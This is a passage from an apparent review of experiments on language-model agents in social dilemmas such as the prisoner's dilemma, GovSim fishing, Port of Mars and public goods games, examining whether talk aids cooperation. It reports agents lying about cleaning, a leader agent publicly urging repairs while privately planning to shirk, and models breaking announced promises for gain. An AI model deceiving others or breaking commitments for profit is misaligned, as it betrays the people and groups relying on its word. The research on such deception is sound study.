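
| Model | With language | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0% without messages |
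| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 74% on average in the seven other conditions |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 53% with messages made of decimal numbers |
| Mistral Large | about 0% | about 0% in every other condition |

Only the GPT-4o row compares language directly with silence. The DeepSeek-V3 row compares language with seven other conditions, one silent and six in which the agents see strings of numbers. Still, language clearly had opposite effects on the two models. GPT-4o's selfish agents always defected in silence but cooperated in 14 of 100 choices with language. DeepSeek-V3's selfish agents usually cooperated despite their persona, and language made them defect more.

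The gap for DeepSeek-V3 was even wider in the ten-round games. In the last round, its selfish pairs cooperated 18% of the time with language and 96% with numerical messages. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 changed direction. Its selfish pairs had almost never cooperated in one-shot games with language, but they did so half of the time in the last round of the ten-round games, where every kind of message produced more cooperation than silence. These games are an odd test of repetition, because the agents knew the number of rounds and, according to the prompt, only the last round's penalty would count. Earlier defections therefore had no direct effect on the final penalty.

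In mixed pairs, messages often seem to express the persona without changing the action. In one exchange between GPT-4o agents, the cooperative agent proposed that both accept a penalty of 1, and the selfish agent replied that self-preservation favoured defecting. Each then did what its message implied, so the cooperative agent took the maximum penalty despite a fairly clear warning. Language had a larger effect in the ten-round games, where GPT-4o's mixed pairs cooperated 53% of the time in the last round with language messages, compared with 19% with numerical ones. Cooperative agents alone can account for at most 50%, so some selfish agents must have cooperated.

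An earlier experiment with the same two personas found that the effect of messages can depend on their language. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) ran 4,320 prisoner's dilemma games with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Messages slightly increased GPT-4o's penalties in all three languages, which the researchers interpret as less cooperation. Messages reduced Llama's penalties in Arabic and in most of the English games but increased them in Vietnamese.

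Total penalties are an imperfect measure of cooperation. In one of the three payoff versions, two cooperators each receive a penalty of 5, while a lone defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives 10. The total is therefore 10 whether one or both players cooperate. The round-by-round choices are easier to interpret. Llama tended to defect more after the first round when players couldn't exchange messages, but it sustained cooperation better when they could.

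### Does talk strengthen the assigned disposition?

Tirapongprasert and colleagues conclude that communication amplifies an agent's underlying disposition. If so, messages should make selfish or deceptive agents defect more and cooperative agents cooperate more. DeepSeek-V3's selfish pairs fit this prediction, but GPT-4o's selfish pairs contradict it, as do Claude Haiku 4.5's in the ten-round games. In the Gemma experiment itself, the deceptive agents defected almost constantly with or without messages, so messages let them lie but did not make them noticeably less cooperative. The clearest evidence of a change in behaviour comes from the neutral agents, which had no assigned disposition beyond maximising their payoff.

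The prompts may also produce some of the apparent amplification. When Buscemi and colleagues asked agents for a natural-language message, they told them to identify with their character, stay in character, and be convincing. The silent condition had no such instruction. Writing a convincingly selfish message and then reading it back before acting reinforces a selfish agent's persona twice, so DeepSeek-V3's fall in cooperation might come more from the instruction to play a character than from the conversation.

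The effects of personas and conversation are also hard to separate in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), which studied a game where two players can share a prize or try to take all of it. Both players split in more than 70% of rounds, and agents with prosocial or principled personas cooperated most consistently. Talk about friendship tended to accompany splitting, while talk about money or revenge tended to accompany stealing. A prosocial persona could produce both the friendly talk and the splitting, so this pattern doesn't show that friendly talk persuades anyone to split.

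Experiments without personas are a fairer test of talk. Lorè and colleagues tested four small models this way and found that messages raised cooperation in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma too. Given this result and the one from the neutral Gemma agents, amplification is too broad a description of the effect of talk. Talk can promote cooperation in repeated play when an agent's words predict its actions and its partner is willing to respond. For a single round, the persona experiments show no consistent effect.

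## Do messages help groups sustain a common resource or a public good?

In a two-player game, an agent that catches its partner in a false promise can defect against that partner alone. In a group that fishes one lake or pays into one pot, an agent usually can't target one member this way, because its choice affects everyone. Success in group experiments can mean what agents contribute or take, what they earn, or whether the resource survives, and messages can improve one of these while making another worse.

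### Fishing from a shared lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a language model share a lake and fish it for up to 12 months. Each month, the agents privately decide how many tons to catch, then see how much each one caught and discuss freely. At the end of the month, the remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and nobody can fish again.

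If the lake holds h tons of fish and the group catches H tons, the lake holds 2(h − H) tons the next month, or 100 if that is less. The stock therefore doesn't shrink as long as the group takes no more than half of it, which is 10 tons for each of the five agents when the lake is full. Agents that each take 10 tons a month for 12 months end up with 120 tons each. If they each try to take 12 tons a month, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the third harvest empties the lake. Each agent ends up with 32 tons. If they each take 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they get nothing more.

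Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same mathematics, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. They ran each model five times per version. The table shows the five models that lasted the full 12 months in at least one run.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average gain per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
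| Claude-3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |

Eight others, including GPT-3.5, Llama-3-70B and Claude-3 Sonnet, never did, and most of them collapsed in the first month. Their failures are weak evidence about the effect of talk, because the first harvest comes before the first discussion, so a group that empties the lake in month one never exchanges a message.

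To measure the effect of talk, Piatti and colleagues removed the discussion phase for the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Overuse, the percentage of an agent's harvests that exceed the sustainable limit, rose by 22% without discussion (the paper's introduction gives 21%). The wording doesn't make clear whether this is a proportional rise or a rise in percentage points. GPT-4o's overuse was 10.8% with discussion, so a proportional rise would bring it to about 13% and a rise in percentage points to about 33%. Neither figure measures how many more lakes survived because the agents could talk.

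The discussions were mostly about how much to take. GPT-4-turbo classified 54% of the messages as negotiation, 45% as sharing information and 1% as excuses or punishment. The paper's introduction again gives a different figure, 62% for negotiation. In most conversations, the agents settled on a limit that the resource could sustain.

Much of the benefit of messages may come from knowing the sustainable limit, which agents can learn without talking to each other. Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, saying that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this universalization, after the moral question "What if everybody did that?" The sentence lengthened survival by an average of four months and raised each agent's gain by 29 units. Agents also had this information before the first harvest, when they had not yet had a chance to talk.

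### What later GovSim studies found

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, reran the fishing version three times per model. Every model they retested passed or failed as it had before. Of the newly tested models, DeepSeek-V3 sustained the fish stock for 12 months with almost the maximum catch, while GPT-4o-mini depleted it in the first month. With the universalization sentence, GPT-4o-mini also sustained the stock for 12 months and reached the maximum catch.

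Preserving the lake did not guarantee high earnings in these runs. GPT-4o preserved it every time, but its agents fished too little and caught only 71 tons each, compared with 120 for GPT-4-turbo. Adding the universalization sentence raised GPT-4o's catch to 116 tons per agent, and the lake still survived every time.

Curvo and colleagues also mixed models to see whether careful agents could restrain a greedy one. In one conversation, after a GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek-V3 agent proposed a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed to it for the next month if everyone else did. Groups with four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent preserved the lake for 12 months in every run. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, one run in three succeeded. With three, the lake lasted only a month, so there was no second harvest for the discussion to influence.

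Curvo and colleagues credit communication for the change in GPT-4o-mini's behaviour. But by the second harvest the agent had also seen a smaller stock and the others' lower catches, either of which could have made it take less. The researchers did not run the mixed groups without messages, which would have separated these causes.

More recent work suggests that silent groups can do much better with different instructions. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) removed the discussion phase from GovSim and compared two ways of prompting the agents to reason. In one condition, they told each agent to predict what the others would do and respond to that prediction. In the other, they told each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource, and then take its own role's share. The second prompt raised the total gain from 207 to 400. This shows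 that overfishing by silent agents depends partly on how they are prompted to reason, but the experiment doesn't measure what talk would have added, because both groups were silent.

Agreeing on a limit is also easier when the lake can support everyone. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote on them. Rules that pass are binding, so the game goes beyond cheap talk. In the hardest version, the fish cannot feed all five agents. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. GovSim also leaves out open conflict between agents, which *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) adds to a sustainability game.

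### Maintaining a settlement on Mars

Port of Mars is a game in which five players compete for points but all lose if their settlement's shared systems fail. The systems wear out every round, and random events such as crop failures damage them further. Players divide their time between repairs and collecting resources for themselves. They can also play "dirty" cards, which earn points but harm the settlement.

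Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, had Gemini 1.5 Flash play all five roles for nine rounds. They gave each player a different degree of concern for others, expressed as an angle of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° or 60°. A player at 0° cares only about its own reward, larger angles put more weight on the others' rewards, and a player at a negative angle prefers the others to do badly.

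The settlement survived in 81% of games when the players held a planning meeting each round and in 71% when they did not. With 100 games in each condition, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The evidence on repairs is stronger, because all five types of player spent less time on them without meetings, and the difference was statistically significant for the players at −15°, 0° and 60°. Meetings had less effect on the more selfish players' use of dirty cards, probably because the players talked a lot about repairs and very rarely about dirty cards.

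The players who did the most to keep the settlement alive earned the least. With meetings, the −15° player spent about 3 blocks of time per round on repairs and averaged 10 points, while the 60° player spent about 7 blocks and averaged 4 points. A selfish player could also use the meeting to get others to do the work. In one game, the −15° player, whom the researchers had made leader, told the group that the port's health came first, then wrote in its private plan that it would spend minimal time on repairs.

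Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, also found that talk helps preserve a resource under stress. GPT-4 agents picked apples, which grew back faster when more were left on the tree. A tree that lost its last apple disappeared for good. A program that picked without restraint played alongside the agents, and the researchers removed more apples at random up to three times per game. Groups that could exchange short messages left more apples and trees than silent groups did. The advantage faded when the losses were both frequent and heavy.

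### Paying into a common pot

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, had six models play a public goods game, each in groups of five copies of itself. Each agent received 20 tokens a round for 20 rounds, and the program multiplied the pot by 1.6, so each token given returned 0.32 tokens to its giver. The researchers counted an agent as cooperating whenever it gave any tokens. The average cooperation rate was 59% without messages, 70% when agents could send only private messages, and 92% when they could message the whole group.

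A cooperation rate that counts any contribution as cooperation can miss much of the effect of messages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents already gave something in every round without messages, so their rate could not rise, but public messages doubled their average contribution from 10 tokens to 20. Each agent ends the round with 26 tokens if all five give 10, and with 32 if all five give 20.

Private messages may help less because the group needs a common plan, and a message to one member doesn't tell the other three what to expect. Seyedin and colleagues also argue that private messages encourage side deals. They report that Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with only private messages (31.5%) than in silence (55.5%). However, the same model cooperated 96% of the time under the same silent conditions in another of their experiments. Each condition had only five games per model, so the 24-point difference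 could easily be noise. The rise for Grok 3 is much less likely to be noise, since it cooperated 4.5% of the time in one silent experiment and 16% in the other, but 95% with public talk.

Some models also contribute heavily without any messages. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played without communicating, again with a multiplier of 1.6. Each round, the agents could join an institution whose members could reward or punish each other. Llama-3.3-70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, contributed 5.4. Messages could therefore raise contributions much more in the o1-mini group than in the Llama group, which was already close to the maximum.

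### When contributions rise but payoffs fall

Madmoun and Lahlou added punishment to their four-player public goods game. After seeing the contributions, a player could spend a token to take 3 tokens from another player. The same four open models from their stag hunt played this game with two multipliers.

| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
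| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

The two multipliers create different kinds of game. If a player gives c tokens, the other three give C in total and the multiplier is m, the player's payoff before any punishment is

(20 − c) + (m/4)(c + C).

Each extra token given changes the giver's payoff by m/4 − 1, where m is the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.6, the giver gets 0.4 tokens back and loses 0.6. With a multiplier of 4.0, which the three OpenAI models also played, the giver gets the whole token back, so the game is no longer a social dilemma. The rise to 100% shows only that messages can get agents to help others when doing so doesn't lower their own payoff.

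In the game with a multiplier of 1.6, which is a real test, contributions rose by 23 percentage points while payoffs fell by almost a third. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the fall to exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation. Exploitation alone cannot lower the average payoff, because what a free rider takes from the others stays within the group. Before punishment, the average payoff per round is 20 plus 0.6 times the average contribution, so it should have risen from about 25.8 to 28.5 tokens. Punishment can lower the average, since each token spent on it destroys four tokens in total. Over the ten rounds stated in the rules, punishment would have had to cost each player about 158 tokens.

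The payoffs at 4.0 suggest a different explanation, which is that the games with messages lasted only six rounds. If everyone contributed fully and nobody punished anyone, each player would earn 800 tokens in ten rounds and 480 in six. The reported payoff is 480, and the three OpenAI models also averaged exactly 480 with messages. The silent games must have lasted longer, because contributions of 55% can earn at most 318 tokens in six rounds, well short of the reported 457.9. The OpenAI models' silent average of 192.1, with no cooperation, is also close to the 200 tokens a player would earn if everyone gave nothing for ten rounds.

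So the games with messages may have lasted six rounds and those without messages ten. If so, the average payoff per round at 1.6 rose with messages, from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens. The published totals are weak evidence that messages reduced the groups' earnings. The contribution rates are more reliable, since they aren't summed over rounds.

### When the group cannot exclude a free rider

Tirapongprasert and colleagues provide clearer evidence that talk can hurt those who cooperate. In their public goods game, four agents share an orchard and choose each round whether to harvest or clean. Harvesters split the apples equally, and cleaners get nothing that round. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners can keep it level. The harvest starts to shrink above 15 units of waste, and no apples grow at 100 units.

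The agents were copies of Gemma-3-12B with the same neutral, benevolent and deceptive personas as in the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the results, in apples per round, when one deceptive agent joined three benevolent ones.

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive agent | 3.76 | 7.13 |
| Each benevolent agent | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Whole group | 10.18 | 11.27 |

The group as a whole earned more with messages, but the deceptive agent gained more than the group did. It earned 3.37 more apples per round, while the three benevolent agents together earned 2.28 fewer. A deceptive agent among three neutral ones gained even more, with its earnings rising from 3.92 to 7.87.

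The deceptive persona had gained little from lying in the prisoner's dilemma. In the orchard game, it claimed to be cleaning in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, whereas the benevolent and neutral agents almost never did so. The other three agents cleaned 62–63% of the time without messages and 71–78% of the time with them, which raised the average number of cleaners among them from about 1.9 a round to between 2.1 and 2.3. The extra cleaning was enough to keep the orchard productive without the deceptive agent's help.

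In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that stops cooperating hurts only the partner that deceived it, but in the orchard, a benevolent agent that stops cleaning reduces the harvest for everyone, including itself. The same problem arises in a public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 1.6. If Ann withholds 20 tokens to punish one free rider, the free rider and the two members who gave their share each lose 8 tokens.

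Talk can therefore benefit free riders even when their lies are easy to detect. The agents in the orchard could see what each member had done in earlier rounds, so they could compare the deceptive agent's claims with its record (apart from the 10% of actions that the program flipped). Tirapongprasert and colleagues add that with a public message, no single listener has to take responsibility for confronting the liar. But the agents also had no way to punish one member alone, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two factors.

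Some games let players act against one member. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game, a player can pay to target a free rider. In the apple game of Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, messages slightly reduced equality between players. The researchers suggest this happened because the agents kept the greedy program away from the apples. If so, talk helped that group exclude a free rider, something the rules of the orchard game did not allow.

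Even without a deceptive agent, more cooperation did not always raise earnings in the orchard. Messages lowered the group's total from 9.38 to 8.38 apples per round when one benevolent agent played with three neutral ones, and from 9.19 to 8.67 when three benevolent agents played with one neutral one. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute this to too much cleaning. When all four agents clean in the same round, nobody picks apples. Groups in this game needed to take turns, which requires more precise messages than a general call to help.

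### Promising an amount

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, compared precise and vague messages. In its phase-transition public goods game, contributions return nothing until the group has contributed enough to complete an initial building phase. Groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents tended to free-ride and got stuck in that phase, while groups of Llama3-8B agents got through it. Commitments to specific amounts made cooperation substantially higher and more stable, while vague slogans helped only a little. The abstract gives no figures for either effect, and both models are small, so the size of the advantage for larger models is unknown.

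Naming a number in a message should help for two reasons. Suppose a project pays off only if its five members give at least 60 tokens in total. If each promises 12 tokens, they can check before contributing that the promises add up to 60, and afterwards they can compare each contribution with what was promised. If each says only "let's all do our part", one may have 5 tokens in mind and another 15, so nobody can tell whether the total will be enough, and a member who gave 5 can still claim to have done its part.

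## Do models keep an announcement when the game is played once?

A promise of 12 tokens helps a group plan only if the member who made it then pays them. In a game played once, nobody can punish a member who doesn't. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models in six such games. They told each model what it had announced and asked what it would do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases, which is lower than the 66.7% expected from a player that ignored its own announcement.

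### How the experiment worked

Each case involves a single model, and the other players don't exist. The prompt contains the rules, an instruction to maximise the model's final payout, what the model "publicly announced", what the other players announced, and a request for an action with a brief reason. The researchers calculate the payoffs as if the other players had done what they announced.

| Game | Choice | Payoff |
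|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | Volunteer or not | 0 for volunteering; otherwise 1 if someone else volunteers and −5 if nobody does |
| Diner's dilemma | Cheap or expensive dish | Enjoyment (5 or 10) minus an equal share of the bill (2 or 8 per dish) |
| El Farol bar | Go or stay | 10 for going if fewer than half go, −5 for going otherwise, 0 for staying |
| Common resource | Catch 0–5 fish | Own catch, or 0 for everyone if the total exceeds 3 fish per player |
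| Public goods game | Give 0–5 tokens | Tokens kept plus an equal share of the pot, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Weakest link | Effort of 0–5 | 3 times the lowest effort minus 2 times one's own |

Shi and colleagues used groups of three, four and five and covered every possible set of announcements. The players are interchangeable, so in the fishing game only the others' total matters. With three players, that makes 66 cases: six possible announcements for the model, each paired with the eleven possible totals for the other two. Over all games and group sizes, each model faced 756 cases. (One table in the paper lists 1,347, but the tables on how consistently the models answered imply 756.)

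The researchers put each case to each model five times and recorded the most frequent answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 93% of cases. Qwen3-30B did so in only 22%, and in another 22% no answer came up more than twice, so its results are much noisier.

### Four kinds of broken announcement

The gain from deviating is the most an agent could earn, if the others do what they announced, minus what it earns by keeping its own announcement. When the gain is above zero, the agent has a profitable opportunity to break its word. Shi and colleagues then sort each broken announcement by its effect on the agent and on the group:

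- **win-win**: the agent earns more and the group does no worse;
- **selfish**: the agent earns more and the group does worse;
- **altruistic**: the agent earns no more and the group does better;
- **sabotaging**: the agent earns no more and the group does no better.

The measure of the group's result differs by game. It is the total contribution in the public goods game, the size of the bill in the diner's dilemma (smaller is better), and the lowest effort by any player in the weakest link game. In the other three games, the result is yes or no: whether anyone volunteered, whether the bar avoided overcrowding, and whether the lake survived.

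Suppose Ann plays the public goods game with two others who have each announced a contribution of 3 tokens. According to the prompt, Ann has announced 4. If all three keep their word, the pot holds 10 tokens and grows to 15. Ann gets back 5 and still has the 1 token she kept, for a total of 6.

| Ann gives | Ann's payoff | Total contribution | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | Selfish |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | Selfish |
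| 4 | 6 | 10 | Announcement kept |
| 5 | 5.5 | 11 | Altruistic |

Ann gains 2 tokens by deviating, since her payoff rises from 6 to 8. Each of the others loses 2 tokens, since their payoffs fall from 7 to 5. In a group of n players, Ann gains 1 − 1.5/n tokens for each token she withholds, so she profits from giving less than she announced unless she announced that she would give nothing.

The public goods game and the diner's dilemma are the only two of these games in which every profitable deviation is selfish, although an agent can also deviate at its own expense to help the group. In the volunteer's dilemma and the El Farol bar, every profitable deviation is win-win. For example, an agent that said it would volunteer can drop out without anyone losing if someone else is volunteering.

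Shi and colleagues describe the fishing game as the only one that allows all four kinds of deviation. Under their stated rules, however, a selfish deviation is impossible, because an agent whose catch makes the lake collapse gets nothing. Their tables still list selfish deviations for this game, in up to 7% of the four-player cases, so either the stated rules or the classification must contain a small error.

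### Which opportunities the models took

*The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that includes the same experiment, gives the rate at which each model took each kind of opportunity, averaged over games and group sizes.

| Model | All announcements broken | Win-win | Selfish | Altruistic | Sabotaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 95% | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 96% | 54% | 21% | 7% |
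| GPT-5 | 64% | 91% | 54% | 21% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59% | 67% | 22% | 49% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 68% | 34% | 21% | 38% |
| Qwen3-235B | 57% | 53% | 52% | 25% | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56% | 82% | 44% | 21% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 68% | 20% | 42% | 22% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29% | 36% | 10% | 28% | 25% |

On average, the models took 72.9% of the win-win opportunities and 38.4% of the selfish ones. Shi and colleagues infer that most models are more willing to take a harmless gain than to profit at the group's expense. The results for individual games don't support this inference. The next table shows how often the models took the main kind of profitable opportunity in each game, calculated from the published rates and averaged over models and group sizes.

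| Game | Kind of opportunity | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| El Farol bar | Win-win | 96% |
| Diner's dilemma | Selfish | 76% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | Win-win | 69% |
| Weakest link | Win-win | 69% |
| Public goods game | Selfish | 66% |
| Common resource | Win-win | About 60% |

When the only profitable move was selfish, the models made it about as often as they took harmless gains in most of the other games. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B made the selfish move at almost every opportunity in both the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, and Gemini 3 Flash did so nearly as often.

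Their selfish rates in the thesis are only 52–54% because some games have both a selfish move and another move that earns the agent more. Suppose an agent in the weakest-link game has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 2. Keeping its word earns −4 points. Cutting its effort to 1 earns 1 point but lowers the group's result, so it counts as selfish. Cutting its effort to 2 earns 2 points and leaves the group's result unchanged. An agent that cares only about its own payoff therefore chooses 2 and is counted as passing up a selfish opportunity.

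Some models kept their word even when breaking it was the only way to gain. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took about 56% of the opportunities to gain this way, Llama-3.3-70B about 44% and DeepSeek-V3.2 about a third. Qwen3-30B took none and kept every announcement in that game.

Honesty alone doesn't explain Qwen3-30B's low overall rate. In the weakest-link game, it passed up a harmless gain in about 80% of cases, which suggests it often failed to find the better move. In the El Farol bar game, it broke at least 75% of its announcements. The record of its answers may also contain errors. In one published example, its explanation supports keeping an announcement to catch no fish, but the recorded action is to catch 5.

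### The rate for a player that ignores its announcement

Suppose an agent in the public goods game always gives 0 tokens. For each set of announcements by the others, the experiment includes six cases, one for each amount the agent might have announced. The agent keeps its announcement only in the case where it announced 0, so it breaks five sixths of its announcements, or 83%. In a game with two options, an agent that always takes the same action breaks 50%. An agent that picks its actions at random has the same expected rates.

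An agent that ignores its announcements would break 66.7% of them on average, because three of the games have two options and three have six. GPT-5-mini matched this pattern exactly, breaking 50% of its announcements in each two-option game and 83% in each six-option game at all three group sizes. Its explanations for breaking an announcement rarely mentioned the announcement.

| Game | Announcements broken, average of nine models | Broken by a player that ignores its own |
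|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's dilemma | 37% | 50% |
| Diner's dilemma | 51% | 50% |
| El Farol bar | 67% | 50% |
| Common resource | 68% | 83% |
| Public goods game | 55% | 83% |
| Weakest link | 61% | 83% |

In all three six-option games, the models kept their announcements more often than a player choosing at random would. In the public goods game they kept 45%, compared with the 17% expected by chance, so the announcement seems to have had some influence on what some of the models chose.

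The headline average understates how often models break their announcements, because it gives the diner's dilemma, with 24 cases per model, as much weight as the public goods game, with 288. Shi and colleagues counted 20,428 broken announcements among roughly 34,000 answers, or 60%. If every answer counts equally, an agent that ignores its announcements would break about 80% of them.

The average rate barely changed with group size (56.7% with three players, 56.0% with four and 57.1% with five), and it showed no clear trend when the researchers extended the two-option games to ten players. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the behaviour is robust, but the rate would be just as stable for a player that ignores its announcement, because that player's rate depends only on the number of options.

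A break rate doesn't measure cooperation, because many of the assigned announcements weren't promises to cooperate. With three players in the diner's dilemma, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each broke half of their announcements, but GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish and DeepSeek-V3.2 always ordered the cheap one. GPT-5 therefore broke every promise to order the cheap dish, while DeepSeek-V3.2 broke only its announcements that it would order the expensive one. With five players, DeepSeek-V3.2 also broke every promise to order the cheap dish.

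In a two-option game, a rate of broken announcements above 50% means the agent tended to do the opposite of what it had announced. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every El Farol case with three or four players. Half of these reversals lowered its payoff, assuming the others kept their word. If it had simply been choosing the best reply to the others' announcements, its own announcement would not have affected its choice.

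### When the others might not keep their word

The four classes depend on the assumption that everyone else does what they announced, but an agent that knows announcements are cheap talk has reason to doubt it. In the volunteer's dilemma, suppose an agent has said it won't volunteer and one other player has said they will. Let q be the chance that nobody else volunteers. Staying out has an expected value of (1 − q) − 5q, or 1 − 6q, and volunteering is worth 0, so the agent should volunteer if q is above 1/6. Shi and colleagues would class volunteering here as sabotaging, because if the other player volunteers as announced, the agent gives up 1 point and the group gains nothing.

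Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a reason of this kind in one fishing case. It had announced 2 fish and the others had announced a combined 7, for a total exactly at the limit of 9. It then caught nothing, explaining that it couldn't trust the figure of 7 to be final. This is again classified as sabotage. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite mistake is also possible. An agent that drops its promise to volunteer may be gambling that someone else will step in, even though nobody has offered to.

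In other published explanations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-30B both write as if the other players had already caught the fish they announced. Both models treated those announcements as final but their own as open to revision, although the rules made no player's announcement binding.

The assumption matters least in the public goods game and the diner's dilemma. Giving less or ordering the expensive dish pays more whatever the others do, so doubts about the other players can't explain a broken promise. These two games therefore give the clearest evidence that several models break promises when doing so pays more. The prompt encouraged this by telling the models to maximise their payout, and it gave them no reason to value keeping their word.

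### Promises that a model makes itself

Assigning the announcements gave every model the same opportunities, but it doesn't show how models treat promises they make themselves. Shi and colleagues expect that a model that breaks an assigned commitment would probably also break one it made itself.

That inference is weak, because a model that was assigned its announcement has no earlier reasoning to be consistent with. Shi concedes in the thesis that an agent might treat its own promises differently. It could break them less often or more often. A model that plans to give nothing could announce 0 tokens, which would lower the break rate without raising cooperation. Or it could announce 5 tokens to encourage the others and then give nothing. That would be deceptive in a way that breaking an assigned announcement can't be, because the model chose the false statement.

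Few one-shot experiments measure whether models keep promises they wrote themselves. Buscemi and colleagues had agents write their own messages in one-shot games, but they report how often the agents cooperated, not how often they kept their promises. In some conditions the agents could send only numbers of their own choosing, which had no agreed meaning, so these messages contained no promise to keep or break.

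The models in *When Agents Lie*, by Shi and colleagues, did choose their own announcements. But each group played ten rounds, so an agent had a reputation to consider even in the first round.

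## Do models keep their announcements when the game is repeated?

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's open model Llama-4-Maverick write their own announcements in the same six games. On average across models and games, the agents broke about 70% of their announcements in the first round and 44% in the tenth. But an agent can become more honest without becoming more cooperative, by announcing that it won't cooperate and then not cooperating.

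Each group had five agents and played ten rounds, and the researchers ran 20 trials for every combination of game and line-up. A round has four steps:

1. Each agent writes a private plan: the action it intends, what it will say, and how it will react to the others.
2. The agents announce an action in turn, with a short message.
3. Each agent reads all the announcements and its own plan, then chooses an action.
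4. The program reveals every action and payoff. Each agent writes a short assessment of each of the others and rates its trust in them from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5.

The next round's planning prompt includes these assessments. They cover only the other agents, so the prompt does not remind an agent of its own broken announcements.

The first round looks much like a one-shot game to the agents. The published prompts don't mention further rounds until the first is over, and they describe the final choice as private even though the program later reveals it to everyone. An agent in the first round therefore has little reason to protect its reputation.

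The first round gives no sign that models are more likely to keep promises they wrote themselves than ones assigned to them. In the public goods game, the three models broke 89–100% of their own first-round announcements. The nine models in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* were assigned their announcements and broke 55% of them on average. The comparison is rough, because the two experiments used different models and many of the assigned announcements weren't promises to cooperate.

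### How much the same model varies

The table shows the share of announcements each model broke in groups of its own copies. The figures in brackets are for the first and tenth rounds.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | 97% (90, 92) | 27% (100, 21) | 98% (96, 98) |
| El Farol bar | 49% (46, 43) | 37% (39, 27) | 99% (100, 99) |
| Common resource | 74% (86, 71) | 54% (95, 41) | 10% (31, 7) |
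| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% (10, 33) | 62% (60, 58) | 66% (98, 70) |
| Public goods game | 26% (97, 5) | 20% (100, 8) | 88% (89, 90) |
| Weakest link | 15% (57, 11) | 0% (0, 0) | 25% (72, 10) |

A single honesty score for each model would hide most of the variation between games. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15.3% in the weakest-link game to 96.7% in the diner's dilemma, Claude's from 0% to 61.9%, and Llama's from 10.2% to 98.6%. The ranking of the models also changed, with Llama the most honest of the three in the fishing game and the least honest in the bar game.

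Shi and colleagues distinguish four patterns over time:

- **Stable and high.** GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round of the diner's dilemma, and Llama broke at least 95% in every round of the El Farol bar game.
- **Fast decline.** Claude's rate in the diner's dilemma fell from 100% to 6% after a single round. In the public goods game, it fell from 100% to 17% after one round, while GPT-5.2's took until the ninth round to fall from 97% to 1%.
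- **Slow decline.** Claude's rate in the fishing game fell from 95% to 41% over the ten rounds, and Llama's in the weakest-link game fell from 72% to 10%.
- **Increase.** GPT-5.2's rate in the volunteer's dilemma rose from 10% to 38% by the sixth round and stayed above 30%.

Some results fit none of these patterns. GPT-5.2's rate in the El Farol bar game moved between 32% and 64% without a clear trend. Llama's rate in the volunteer's dilemma dropped from 98% to 41% after the first round, then climbed back to about 70%.

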